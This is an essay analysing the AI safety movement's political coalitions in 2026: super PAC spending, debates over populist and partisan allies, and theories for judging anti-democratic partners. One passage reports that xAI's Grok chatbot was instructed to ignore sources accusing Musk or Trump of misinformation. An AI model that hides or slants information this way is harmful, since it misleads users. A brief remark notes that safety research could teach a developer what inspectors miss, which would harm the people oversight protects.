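Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in 2026. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Public First, which Carson also co-founded, wants stricter regulation. Its nonprofit arm has received $40 million from Anthropic, according to McHugh's *Leading AI safety advocate likely to run for president*. Leading the Future, whose backers include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, wants light federal rules.

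NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count and that 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won. That spending is well above Gage's total for safety and populist committees together, so the figures evidently depend on what is included. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates had won when two of its races were still uncalled. Its higher success rate (85 per cent, against 59 per cent for Public First) is a poor guide to its influence because it gave to many candidates in safe seats. Industry committees did badly in contested races. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counts cryptocurrency and AI committees together and reports that they lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. They had put $74.7 million into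 the losing campaigns and $28.3 million into the winning ones.

*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Public First spent millions on Republicans as well as Democrats, but most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. Backing one party would have been better if the only goal were to win seats, but passing a law still takes at least four Republican senators, and the Republicans a committee supports are the ones who might vote for it or persuade colleagues. The losses therefore hurt the safety coalition among Republicans, where it was already weakest.

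Little of the result can be credited to Carson's network or the breadth of its alliances, though he called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes a national swing that carried Democrats to victory even in Texas and South Carolina, and notes that both AI networks largely stopped directly supporting candidates in most general elections. CBS News points to an unpopular war in Iran and high fuel prices as factors in the Alaska result.

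Rogue AI agents and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September also moved public opinion on AI within weeks, which years of coalition-building had not done. After Coxon resigned, the pollster David Shor found that the importance voters attached to AI had risen as much in one week as in the previous year. In his figures, which Zvi reproduces, 64 per cent of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Large majorities in both parties wanted immediate government action, though AI still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues. By election day, two thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to the NBC exit poll that NDTV Profit cites, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres.

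The race the networks fought hardest shows how little one can infer from a single result. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's AI law, lost the Democratic primary for a Manhattan congressional seat in June by about 35 per cent to 39. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, and Public First spent $15 million for him. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* points out that the winner, Micah Lasher, was the favourite from the start. The retiring incumbent endorsed him, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg backed him with at least $10 million. In his victory speech, Lasher said he would not take his cues from either AI company.

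This win narrowed Leading the Future's own coalition. Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI employees protested, and Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder, said he would not give again. The network also spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida but backed state AI rules that its funders oppose.

Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, now also recommends a "broad coalition" because, as he correctly says, an AI law needs 60 Senate votes to pass. But when opponents of strict rules ask for a broad coalition, they are also asking to join the negotiations that weaken the bill. A coalition can become so broad that it includes the people whose conduct the law is supposed to restrain.

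### Leicht's case against a mass movement

Leicht objects to building a popular movement, which is one way to broaden a coalition. He thinks AI safety is a bad subject for one because its demands have to keep changing. Suppose campaigners had rallied people around strict rules for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers have since found other ways to make models more capable, and Leicht considers such a rule basically unworkable now. A small group of experts can drop an outdated demand, but a crowd that has marched for it may call the change a betrayal. Leicht thinks the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union succeeded because it had a single fixed goal, and that its supporters could not easily have moved to another cause. The example is disputable, since Nigel Farage has drawn many of the same voters into a party that campaigns mainly on immigration.

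Supporters of AI safety also have no simple way to tell whether they are winning, because they cannot count extinctions that did not happen. Road safety campaigners could count road deaths, which let them move from seat belts to speed limits. Some apparent victories for AI safety could do harm. For example, if public pressure stopped companies from releasing their best models, the companies might keep using them in private. Leicht expects that, without a visible measure of success, members will drift towards causes with more immediate appeal, such as jobs, the environment or hostility to big companies.

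In Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*, Shakeel Hashim calls safety concerns "a very junior partner" in the coalition against AI. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed to ban new data centres until Congress had passed laws that made AI "safe and effective", shared out its economic gains and stopped it from raising electricity bills. Sanders spoke at length about extinction when he announced the bill, but Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential" for problems such as deepfakes and electricity costs. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who fears extinction, went to a British protest in February 2026 organised by PauseAI and a left-leaning group. He wrote afterwards that it had felt like a general protest against big technology companies, and that he did not want to lend weight to such a protest. Some opponents of AI companies dismiss talk of extinction as part of the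 industry's advertising, according to Understanding AI.

Leicht also worries that organisers would spoil the public support they already have. The moratorium failed because senators thought the opposition was spontaneous. If safety funders had organised that opposition beforehand, the moratorium's supporters could have traced the phone calls back to them, and senior Trump administration officials were already watching where safety money went. Research on protest suggests that radical groups can help moderate ones, but only when the public can tell them apart. Leicht doubts the public could do so here, because the same funders would be paying for both.

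Transformer reports several replies. Alex McCoy of Humans First calls Leicht's attitude a kind of "anti-politics". He argues that Congress will eventually pass something on AI, and that the organised groups that turn up will shape it. Safety researchers can never match the industry's money and need allies who bring other kinds of power. John Sherman defends his wide outreach as a set of "side roads" to the subject of extinction. Akshyae Singh, who trains online creators to talk about AI safety, complains that people in the field rarely try anything without firm proof that it will work. No such proof exists for a broad movement because nobody has built one yet. Hashim shares much of Leicht's pessimism but suspects that taking advantage of rising populism may be the only way to get extinction onto the agenda at all.

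Events in 2026 weaken Leicht's fear that a movement would look artificial, since a senator who has watched 43 cities vote against data centres can hardly think that a few foundations invented the anger. The same events also weaken the case for building a movement. If frightening incidents can rouse the public without a movement's help, money might do more good if spent on preparing workable bills for when legislators ask for them.

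Leicht favours many small organisations with particular constituencies over a narrow elite acting alone. He gives Encode as an example because it combined advocacy by young people with legislation against child sexual abuse material. In his later essay, he also asks for separate political committees for Republicans, Democrats, supporters of a pause and supporters of free markets. Opponents would then have no single target to attack, and each group could explain AI safety to its own side.

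This arrangement would spread influence across the political spectrum without requiring its members to share an office, a budget or a leader. It might also limit the damage from a disreputable partner, who would embarrass one organisation instead of all of them. That protection depends on whether outsiders can tell the groups apart, and they seem to have trouble doing so even with AI companies. McHugh cites Politico polling in which Americans did not notably distinguish Anthropic from other AI companies, and more of them thought its chief executive was a Republican than a Democrat.

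### Whether partisan support helps or harms

Many people in the movement hesitate to fund partisan groups because they worry that if one party adopts AI safety, the other will turn against it. In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (30 November 2026), Garrison argued that this fear is misplaced when an issue is already popular. He wrote that a politician who takes up a popular cause looks better without making the cause look worse.

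His main evidence is that Trump has backed down on two major issues in his second term, tariffs and the deployment of federal forces in Minneapolis, both times under fierce partisan criticism. The criticism worked because the policies were unpopular. Partisan attacks on Joe Biden's border policy did not make him want a looser border either, because voters disliked that policy too. And when Sanders opposed Flock cameras, which record passing cars' number plates, many people on the right shared his post, saying they disliked him but he was right about this.

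These are a handful of chosen cases, and they mostly concern policies that a president could reverse alone. Climate change is a less encouraging precedent. Many measures against it have had majority support in American polls for years, but Republican politicians still mostly oppose them. A senator from a safe Republican state has more to fear from primary voters than from the general public, which is why The New Republic doubts that the fourth vote will ever appear. A cause can therefore be popular nationally and still lose in the Senate because one party's activists think it belongs to the other party.

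AI may not have become a partisan issue yet. Shor's poll found support for government action in both parties, and Brendan Steinhauser says Trump's voters want safeguards. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective expects members of Congress to fear voters on this issue much more than the industry's spending. If he is right, partisan support would do little harm as long as it came from both sides.

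Garrison also favours reaching out to right-wing groups that focus on AI risk and funding them. He doubts they would turn down a donor for also supporting the left, since companies routinely give to both parties. He makes a possible exception for famously partisan donors, such as George Soros or Charles Koch. He disagrees with the cautious funders more about whether allies have to sound neutral than about whom to include.

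Garrison most wants to reach Trump, who he thinks may be the only person able to bring about a pause in the most advanced AI development without anyone else's agreement. Getting Trump to do something he expects to hurt the stock market would be extremely hard, so Garrison wants to make the issue so prominent, among so many large and mostly partisan audiences, that ignoring it would be worse for Trump than acting. Nobody has to befriend Trump to apply this kind of pressure, but a bargain with him might require it, and those in the movement who consider him a danger to democracy would then have to decide what they were willing to give him in return.

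## What anti-democratic partners can cost a coalition

An ally who wants to weaken ordinary people's political power may bring votes and an audience and still leave a coalition worse off. He can gain respectability from the coalition, pull its demands towards his own, or drive other members away. He can also gain knowledge and tools he would otherwise lack, or end up in charge of the law the coalition campaigned for. Each of these harms arises only under certain conditions, and the best evidence on the gain in respectability comes from elections, where people face different choices from those in a campaign about AI.

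### Making a partner respectable

People often keep quiet about views they expect others to condemn. If a famous scientist signs a letter beside a politician who wants to ignore election results, some onlookers may decide that ignoring election results is less shameful than they had thought. This can matter even if nobody changes their mind about elections, because people who already agreed with the politician may now feel free to say so.

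In *From Extreme to Mainstream*, Leonardo Bursztyn, Georgy Egorov and Stefano Fiorin (2020) measured how quickly people can lose their inhibitions about expressing anti-immigrant views. Two weeks before the 2016 US presidential election, they recruited more than 400 people online in eight states that Trump was almost certain to win. They offered each participant a small payment to authorise a one-dollar donation to a strongly anti-immigration organisation. Of those who believed their choice would stay anonymous, 54 per cent agreed, compared with 34 per cent of those told that a researcher might contact them about it. Among participants who first read a forecast that Trump was certain to win their state, the gap disappeared, with 47 per cent agreeing in private and 46 per cent in public. The forecast made people less embarrassed to express hostility to immigrants but did not make them more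 hostile, since private support was, if anything, slightly lower.

In *Parliamentary Representation and the Normalization of Radical Right Support*, Vicente Valentim (2021) found a similar effect among real parties. Voters for the radical right often hide their choice from interviewers, so the gap between a party's official vote share and its share in post-election surveys gives a rough measure of stigma. Many countries give seats only to parties that win a minimum share of the vote. Valentim compared parties that just cleared that minimum with parties that just missed it. Their vote shares were almost the same, but voters were more willing to admit backing those that entered parliament.

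A joint letter on AI is a much weaker signal than either of these. An election shows how many people share a view, and a seat in parliament brings speaking time and official standing, whereas a letter shows only that some respectable people will join someone for one purpose. Neither study tested whether respect earned on one subject carries over to another, which is the concern for a coalition on AI. The effect is probably largest for an obscure figure whom the movement introduces to a new public, and should be small for someone like Steve Bannon, who has worked in the White House and hosts a popular political show. A paid post or a regular place on conference programmes would also raise a partner's standing more than one signature among hundreds.

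Once a partner has gained respectability, taking it away may achieve little. In *Democracy in America?*, Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik (2020) asked a nationally representative sample of about 1,700 Americans to choose between pairs of invented candidates, whose party, policies and respect for democratic rules varied at random. A candidate who took an undemocratic position, such as closing polling stations in areas that favoured the other party, lost about 12 per cent of his vote share on average. But Graham and Svolik estimated that only about 3.5 per cent of voters would turn against their otherwise preferred candidate for taking such a position. They also studied a 2017 congressional election in Montana, in which the Republican candidate assaulted a reporter the day before the polls opened, when many people had already voted by post. People who voted after the assault punished him only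 to a limited extent.

The voters in Graham and Svolik's study had only two candidates to choose from, so punishing one meant accepting the other's policies. Someone who dislikes a campaign's new ally can join another group or stay at home, so a campaign may lose objectors faster than a party does. But if voters will overlook an attack on democracy for the sake of tax policy, people who think AI may kill everyone have a far stronger reason to overlook one. The study also suggests that a politician's followers would not desert him if some AI researchers disowned him.

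### Alliances held together by a word

A partner can redirect a coalition without winning an argument if the coalition's members use the same word for different things. The AI researcher Andrew Critch calls such a group a conflationary alliance. *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences* (2023) describes about thirty conversations, mostly with academics, in which he asked people what they meant when they called themselves conscious. He counted seventeen different answers, including introspection, wakefulness and the sense of balance. Over 80 per cent of the people he told about the other answers seemed surprised. Nearly all of them valued what they meant by the word, so they could agree that conscious beings deserve protection without noticing that they disagreed about which beings are conscious.

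Critch claims that the alliance grows because of the confusion. Every additional meaning brings in people who care about it, and a precise definition would split them up again. Such alliances therefore last longer if their members resist clarification, whether on purpose or from habit. Critch admits that his evidence is thin, because he took few notes and reported the answers from memory years later. One reader, Raemon, found the concept useful but thought the second half of the essay would not have persuaded anyone who doubted that such an alliance existed around consciousness.

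Critch lists "safety" as another likely case, though he does not argue for it. To a researcher who fears extinction, safe AI means AI that cannot escape human control. To a parent it may mean a chatbot that does not encourage a child to self-harm, and to a nationalist it may mean American technology that China cannot obtain. An autocrat could sincerely want safe AI and mean AI that never helps his opponents. A bill with "safety" in its title could satisfy all of these people except the researcher.

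A call for "human control" is even more useful to someone who wants unchecked power, because he can support it without saying which humans should have control. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that "Keeping Humans In Charge" was one of the priorities in the declaration that Bannon signed, and that the safety movement's new allies do not necessarily share its most extreme fears. Avoiding concentration of power is another of the declaration's themes, according to TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*, so the declaration is less vague than that heading. It is much harder for a would-be autocrat to hide his aims while supporting a demand that specifies who must be able to stop whom.

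The easiest protection is to admit the ambiguity. In *Conflationary Alliances*, the introduction to his series on the subject, Critch says he tries not to build alliances on confused words unless he is willing to tell everyone that they may mean different things by them. He expects a constant tension between clarifying such a word and keeping people on the same team.

People in the movement disagree about whether such alliances backfire. In *Joseph Miller's Quick takes*, Miller, an organiser of PauseAI UK, announced in February 2026 a joint protest with Pull the Plug, a new group concerned mainly with harms AI already causes. He wrote that most people in AI safety supported broad protests in theory but had misgivings once they met the other groups. Another forum user doubted that most supported them even in theory, saying that many people feared conflationary alliances would backfire and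 that the Trump administration already showed this to some extent. Miller replied that he had only anecdotes, but that most people he had spoken to wanted to use the public's many other worries to gain support for shared policies.

A third participant gave a better reason for caution. The policies he thought would help were drastic, such as forbidding private individuals to own more than eight specialised AI chips, or negotiating an international pause with China. He thought politicians would adopt such measures only if they understood the danger nearly accurately, and that talk of unrelated present harms made the danger harder to explain. He said he would feel differently if the right policy were already popular and needed only a few more supporters. His argument is strong against seeking a pause with the support of people who mostly want something else. It is weaker against a joint campaign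 for independent testing, which people can support for many reasons and which would look much the same whichever reason prevailed.

Others objected to Pull the Plug's demand that the British government fund citizens' assemblies on AI and carry out their decisions. One forum user expected a disaster, arguing that much of the public had been wrong about vaccines, genetically modified crops and nuclear power. Another answered that an assembly pays a small number of people to study a subject with experts before deciding. In this exchange, the doubts about ordinary people's judgment came from the AI safety side, while its partner, Pull the Plug, wanted to give the public more power.

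As a precaution, Joseph Miller had kept PauseAI UK's own name, sign-up page and demands about slowing down the most advanced AI. This protects a campaign's wording, but not necessarily what spectators remember of it. The older fear, as Transformer describes it, is that everyday concerns will push the risk of extinction out of legislation altogether. McCoy of Humans First answers that people who talk about their jobs may also believe in the catastrophe, but feel the threat to their jobs first.

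### The National Conservatism dispute

Some members leave a coalition because they cannot bear a newcomer's company, and others because the coalition has started to insult them to please the newcomer's followers. Both problems came up in September 2025, after Geoffrey Miller spoke at the National Conservatism conference in Washington. Miller, who has no known relation to the protest organiser, is a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico and had belonged to the AI safety community for years. The conference had about 1,200 registered participants, many of them Trump administration staff, and JD Vance had made his name there before he became vice-president.

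In *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (2025), Miller argues that safety advocates, most of whom lean left, were neglecting allies in the party that controlled the White House and Congress. He appealed to what those allies already valued, telling them that superintelligence would ruin survival, education, work, marriage and religion. He compared AI systems to immigrants who would take people's jobs and never assimilate, and called the developers "betrayers of our species, traitors to our nation, apostates to our faith". He called for a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, and told an audience hostile to Beijing that China's leader might be persuaded to stop because only the AI would win the race.

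When a press account of the speech appeared on LessWrong, one reader asked whether the movement really had to ally with such people. Another replied that allies need not be friends, and that the United States had fought beside the Soviet Union in the Second World War. The comparison supports both sides, because that alliance defeated Hitler but also left the Soviet Union in control of eastern Europe for more than forty years.

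The most persistent critic, who writes as dr_s, accused the people then leading the US government of ignoring the law, and thought that working with their supporters raised a question of complicity. He was willing to set this aside if human survival was at stake, but he also expected the alliance to fail. Many of the speakers' complaints were that AI had liberal opinions, and a company could satisfy them by building a chatbot with conservative opinions, without reducing the danger of extinction. He also thought Trump's movement depended on personal loyalty, so the coalition could lose most of these allies overnight if Trump changed his mind. He would have trusted the Catholic Church more, because he expected it to hold to its principles.

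Miller asked how many of Trump's supporters dr_s had talked to about AI. Dr_s replied that the evidence was the quotations in the press account and how the movement had behaved on other issues. Events since then have partly contradicted dr_s. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that in May 2026 more than 60 of Trump's allies, including Bannon, urged him to have the most powerful models tested and approved before release, although the White House favoured light regulation. In September Trump was calling warnings about AI a hoax, and Bannon was still giving them. Activists with their own audiences can disagree with the president, but a Republican senator who needs his endorsement may not be able to. Dr_s may therefore still be right about the legislators whose votes a law would need.

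Another commenter asked what the two sides would ally on. He expected national conservatives to oppose basic income and not to support technical safety research, and he thought people who wanted the United States to leave the United Nations were unlikely to seek joint controls on AI chips with China. A defender of the alliance counted eleven complaints in the press account, only two of which were about protecting jobs. He thought the two sides could agree on many of the others, especially the refusal to let Silicon Valley rule without accountability, and he considered conservatives more promising partners than the left-wing researchers who study bias in AI.

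A commenter replied that this applied two standards. Many left-wing critics of AI also oppose unaccountable technology companies and the race with China, and they were more likely to support technical safety research and measures to keep ordinary people from losing economic power. The movement could consistently ally with both groups, with neither, or with whichever had more in common with it. Choosing the one with less in common looked to the commenter like a political preference. The defender also argued that conservatives held far more power. That was a good argument in September 2025 but has been weaker since the midterms, though a new federal law still needs some Republican support.

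The consistency argument also applies to exclusion, which can itself drive partners away if the movement applies it unevenly. A movement that excludes a nationalist because he threatens democracy has to apply the same test to a left-wing revolutionary who opposes technology, or to one of its own members who would hand AI to a single authority. If it tests only the nationalist, conservatives have reason to think the rule is partisan. Miller already thought so. He complained that the community ostracised anyone on the right, and doubted that Anthropic would gladly hire an open Trump supporter for its safety team, however able.

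Kaj Sotala, a long-standing LessWrong writer, gave the clearest sign of the opposite cost. He had expected to applaud an effort to address conservatives in their own language, but he found that the talk demonised much of the AI safety community. It named rationalists, the community around LessWrong, among the believers in a cult of superintelligence. He thought that anyone it convinced would distrust the people who had worked hardest on the problem. Miller answered that regulation and treaties would not be enough, and that moral stigma was campaigners' main power. Miller regarded much technical safety work as a way for companies to look responsible while they continued to race.

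Neither of them was talking about democracy, and nothing in the exchange shows that any group left the movement because of the speech. But it shows how recruiting a new partner can harm a coalition before he has done anything, through what someone says to win him over. Miller could have told the same audience that superintelligence threatened their families without attacking atheists and rationalists. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader asked whether he really opposed atheism and transhumanism, the use of technology to go beyond human limits, and called it manipulative to talk as though he did. Miller replied that he had been an atheist for decades and was now agnostic, and that he accepted modest genetic selection but not the replacement of humanity by machines.

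### Elon Musk and the uses of safety research

AI safety research is useful even to people who do not care about anyone else's safety. A method that reliably makes an AI follow its owner's instructions works as well for someone planning a coup as for a hospital. Developers can also use tests for dangerous abilities to find out which ones a system has. A partner who sits in on unpublished research, sends staff for training or helps to plan inspections can learn how to build an obedient system and what inspectors will miss. Signing a public letter teaches the partner none of this, and reading published work teaches little. The risk of including such a partner therefore depends almost entirely on what members share. Withholding research is also risky, because a careless developer who cannot get safety methods may build a dangerous system.

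Elon Musk is the best-known partner whose aims later came into dispute. He signed the 2023 pause letter and then, as TAG24 notes, joined the race by founding xAI. A suspicious reader could say that a pause for the leading developers would have given a latecomer six months to catch up. A more generous one could say that he wanted everyone to stop and, when nobody did, preferred to have some control over the result. His actions fit both accounts. The letter gave him no secret knowledge, and it gained him no time because nobody paused. He did get some credit for caution, but the campaign had already benefited from his fame.

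Ngo said in his talk that Musk wanted xAI to build an AI that sought the truth as far as possible. The commenter Isopropylpod offered a counterexample. In February 2025, users found that Grok, xAI's chatbot, had been instructed to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. The company blamed a new employee and withdrew the instruction. Isopropylpod considered the employee a scapegoat and thought it much simpler to believe that Musk had wanted the censorship and backed down when people noticed.

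Ngo disagreed about which explanation was simpler, and objected that an inference was far from the "literal written evidence" Isopropylpod had promised. Another commenter, mako yass, drew nearly the opposite conclusion. He reasoned that if Grok had been criticising Musk until someone added an instruction, xAI had apparently not trained it to protect him. Such training would have been harder to detect than an instruction, though he still thought the instruction was really bad.

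Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, agreed that the case was ambiguous but did not think much depended on it. He said Musk had shown he was willing to censor by calling for the prosecution of journalists who criticised him or the Trump administration, and that the remaining question was when he would have the opportunity. Habryka offered an even bet that within twelve months Musk would openly carry out and endorse censorship of such criticism. Ngo basically agreed. He now guessed that Musk had a principled belief in decentralisation and a desire for power, and that the desire for power would win when the two seriously conflicted.

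This revised reading is more useful to a coalition than asking whether Musk was sincere in 2023. A man can sincerely support a letter about AI laboratories and still act differently once he owns one. Partners with little power have had few chances to abuse it, so their record is weaker evidence than it seems. Members deciding whether to share research with someone would do better to ask what he could do with it if he became much more powerful, since they cannot take the knowledge back.

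### Steve Bannon and who would run the law

The case for Bannon as an ally rests mainly on the people he can reach. He helped bring opposition to the moratorium on state AI laws into a Republican Senate, and he has kept attacking the AI companies against the wishes of the White House. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute told The Philadelphia Inquirer that AI was the only issue on which Bannon, Sanders, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck were "fighting for the same thing". Leicht gives another reason, though not as praise for Bannon. He argues that David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, attacked effective altruists more than he attacked people worried about jobs because no Republican senator was an effective altruist, so insulting them did him no harm inside the party. Allies on the right would make such attacks politically riskier.

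Bannon also describes the problem in terms any supporter of democracy could accept. In Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion*, he asks whether the "tech bros" or the American people will run the country and decide its direction. Sanders made a similar point in Washington in September 2026 when he demanded that the people, not a handful of oligarchs, make the decisions about AI.

Bannon's remedies are less reassuring. Scripps News' *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground* reports that Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, while Bannon told the same audience that the answer was executive action, not legislation. He wanted pressure on Trump to act alone. Executive action may be the quickest route to a pause, and presidents of both parties have used executive orders. But it leaves the decision to one man, and Bannon told The Economist in October 2025 that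 Trump would get a third term, which the Constitution does not allow. Whether that remark makes Bannon an anti-democratic actor depends on the test used, but it is reason enough to look carefully at any plan of his that enlarges the president's powers.

The break with China that he wants might slow China down, but it would also make a treaty for a global halt harder to reach. The Straits Times' *Sanders, Bannon warn of AI dangers in rare left-right alignment* reports that the break would cover advanced chips, American capital and the hiring of Chinese nationals by American AI laboratories. He also accuses AI companies that ask for safety rules of using the crisis to build "a cartel". That accusation could easily extend to safety groups that take money from Anthropic.

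Some critics doubt that the agreement on AI goes deep enough to last. Salon's *Summoning the demon* (2025) traces the pressure for regulation among Trump's supporters to religious prophecy and an old hostility to technology billionaires such as Musk, but suggests that this might still be enough to move Congress. Leicht calls the populists' commitments to safety incidental. He argues that politicians out of power can propose a strict bill without having to pass it, and that nobody knows what they would do if they had to govern. He preferred a deal with the technology investors then advising Trump, because they at least understood how AI worked. Bannon has been more consistent than Leicht's argument would predict, but he has not had to govern either.

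The most serious harm would come after a victory. If Congress or the president adopted what Bannon and the other signatories asked for in May 2026, no company could release a powerful model without the government's approval. Safety advocates have asked for something similar for years. An official who can block a model because it helps people make biological weapons may also be able to delay one because it criticises the president, and can justify both decisions on safety grounds. In July 2025, the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* had already required federal agencies to buy only language models that met its standard of ideological neutrality. A general power of approval would extend government control beyond federal purchases to the models everyone else may use.

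No partner has to plan this from the beginning. Ngo cites environmentalism as a warning, saying its laws became the biggest obstacle to building clean energy in the United States. A commenter thought he blamed the movement for too much, since oil, gas and coal companies were causing climate change anyway. Even so, people with a legal power to block projects can use it against wind farms as well as coal mines. Anti-democratic partners make the risk worse because they are more likely to want the power for its own sake and may bargain for a version of the law that leaves it with their allies.

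The wording of the law can reduce this risk more than the choice of allies can. Congress could give the power to approve to an independent body, limit that power to published technical tests, let companies appeal to a court, and make the power expire unless legislators renew it. A partner who supports testing but fights all of these limits gives others reason to suspect that he wants the power for something other than safety. But each limit also gives a reckless company another way to delay an order that might be urgent, as Wiblin's complaint about Anthropic's draft bill shows.

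## How to judge whether an actor is anti-democratic

Coalition members may agree to keep out anti-democratic partners and still disagree about who they are. What an actor says about democracy may not match its effect on democracy, since a company that praises democracy may build something voters can't remove, and a writer can attack democracy for years without harming it. Philosophers have long argued about how a free society should treat people who would end its freedom, and political scientists have listed warning signs. Both groups were mostly thinking about governments and parties, so their ideas need some adjustment before a coalition uses them to choose partners in a campaign about AI.

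### Whether to tolerate the intolerant

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that if a society tolerates everyone without limit, people who want to destroy tolerance will succeed. *Karl Popper on the Paradoxes of Tolerance and Democracy* (1945) reproduces the argument from a note to his book *The Open Society and Its Enemies*. Popper thought it would be "most unwise" to suppress intolerant speakers while argument and public opinion keep them in check. But he wanted society to keep the right to use force, because some movements forbid their followers to listen to argument and teach them to answer it with fists or pistols.

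People now quote this note to justify banning far-right rallies and parties. The political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *Yes, You Do Have to Tolerate the Intolerant*, objects that they leave out Popper's reservations. He argues that a free society has to stop people who attack minorities or plan coups, but should only criticise people who hold ugly opinions and obey the law, partly because the powerful nearly always decide whom to censor. His reading fits the book as a whole, in which Popper asks how institutions can limit the damage that bad rulers do. It fits the end of the note less well, because Popper says there that incitement to intolerance should be a crime, like incitement to murder, and does not mention violence.

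Mounk's view allows private groups to exclude people, because freedom of association includes the freedom not to associate. The AI safety movement cannot ban or imprison anyone, and refusing to share a platform with someone needs much less justification than imprisoning them.

The liberal philosopher John Rawls thought an intolerant group would have no right to complain if it lost its freedom, because it would take freedom away from others. But *Toleration* (2015), an entry in a reference work on Rawls, explains that this alone does not give others the right to suppress the group. Rawls would restrict it only when the tolerant "sincerely and with reason" believe that their own security and the institutions of liberty are in danger. *Rawls on Toleration and Equal Liberty* (2011) connects this restraint to his belief that just institutions win the loyalty of people who live under them.

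In *Militant Intolerant People*, Vicente Medina finds that belief too optimistic. Intolerant groups on the fringe of society may feel alienated and become more radical. In Weimar Germany and 1930s Spain, extremists used their freedom to help bring down democracy. Medina also points out that Rawls, in his later work, would limit political speech only in a constitutional crisis, when free institutions can no longer work or protect themselves.

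AI makes waiting for a crisis more dangerous. If a small group could take over a country using AI that obeyed only them, it might be too late for anyone to respond by the time everyone recognised the crisis. But people can imagine almost anyone posing such a danger, so Rawls's requirement that they believe in the danger "with reason" still matters.

### Militant democracy

Karl Loewenstein, a lawyer who left Germany after Hitler came to power, wanted democracies to act much sooner. In *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, I*, Loewenstein (1937) argued that fascism had no real ideology and was only a technique for taking and keeping power. Fascists used elections, free speech and seats in parliament to make democracy unworkable, while their private armies frightened everyone else. Democracies allowed this because the law treated all parties alike, including those that would abolish the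 law. He concluded that democracy "must become militant" and temporarily suspend some rights to save them.

Loewenstein argued that a technique is easier to defeat than an idea, because lawmakers can take away its tools, such as party militias and political uniforms. He was answering the objection that no government can suppress an idea, as when Germany outlawed socialism from 1878 to 1890 and the Social Democrats came back. His answer amounts to judging a movement by its conduct, whatever it claims to believe.

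Loewenstein's evidence shows that the effect of laws against anti-democratic groups depends heavily on the people who apply them. The Weimar Republic had a law to protect itself, but Bavaria openly defied it and unsympathetic judges weakened it. *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, II* (Loewenstein, 1937) describes three countries that acted more firmly. Finland passed laws against its Communists under pressure from a semi-fascist movement, then used the same laws against that movement when it rebelled, and remained a democracy. Austria's government banned subversive groups of every kind in May 1933. Nine months later the chancellor, Engelbert Dollfuss, crushed the Socialists, who were loyal to the constitution, and set up a one-party state. In Estonia, President Konstantin Päts used emergency powers to stop a fascist plot, and Loewenstein praised him for preserving democracy "by undemocratic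 methods". Loewenstein expected the emergency to be temporary, but Päts was still in power, without legal opposition parties, when the Soviet Union occupied the country in 1940.

Loewenstein ended by calling for an "authoritarian" democracy in which liberal-minded men would apply discipline for liberal ends. Croce (2024), in *Democracy constrained or militant*, argues that Loewenstein's theory is a form of conservatism that can harm democracy. e-flux's *Trump and the History of "Militant Democracy" in the US* summarises an essay by Udi Greenberg, who says the approach influenced the American government during the Second World War, when the government held Japanese Americans in detention camps. The camps illustrate how loosely officials can use the word "threat", although racial hostility could explain them without Loewenstein's influence.

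### Two tests from political science

In *The Breakdown of Democratic Regimes* (1978), the political scientist Juan Linz divided parties into loyal, semi-loyal and disloyal. A loyal party seeks power only through elections and gives it up unconditionally when it loses. It rejects violence and violent language, and never asks the army to help it win or keep office. It takes part in elections and parliament as long as it has the civil liberties that fair politics requires. When democracy is in danger, it will govern with opponents it dislikes or support them in office. It has no secret dealings with disloyal groups, refuses their help if it would have to tolerate their attacks on democracy in return, and reports plots to the legitimate government. It also wants heads of state, judges and soldiers to have only narrow political roles.

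Disloyal parties reject the democratic system and would use almost any means to end it. Semi-loyal parties may follow the rules themselves, but they excuse, hide or play down their allies' violations. Linz thought a common sign of a semi-loyal party was that it felt closer to extremists on its own side than to democrats on the other.

Groups in a coalition can easily become semi-loyal. Suppose a safety group keeps quiet about a politician's attempt to overturn an election because he has promised to vote for its bill. The group has not attacked democracy, but it is semi-loyal by Linz's standard. It could avoid this by criticising him in public while working with him on the bill, though he might then withdraw his vote.

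In *How Democracies Die* (2018), Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt developed Linz's work into four warning signs, so that people could recognise an authoritarian politician before he took office.

| Warning sign | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Weak commitment to democratic rules | Willingness to break the constitution; calls to cancel elections, ban organisations or restrict basic rights; support for coups or insurrections; refusal to accept credible election results |
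| Denial that opponents are legitimate | Calling rivals subversives or a threat to the nation's existence or way of life; baseless claims that they are criminals or foreign agents |
| Tolerance or encouragement of violence | Links to armed groups; support for mob attacks; refusal to condemn supporters' violence; praise for political violence in the past or elsewhere |
| Readiness to restrict opponents' civil liberties | Support for wider libel laws or limits on protest and criticism; threats to punish critics; praise for repression by other governments |

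Levitsky and Ziblatt consider even one sign a reason for concern. In their judgment, Trump showed all four before his election in 2016, and Richard Nixon was the only other major-party presidential candidate in a century to show any.

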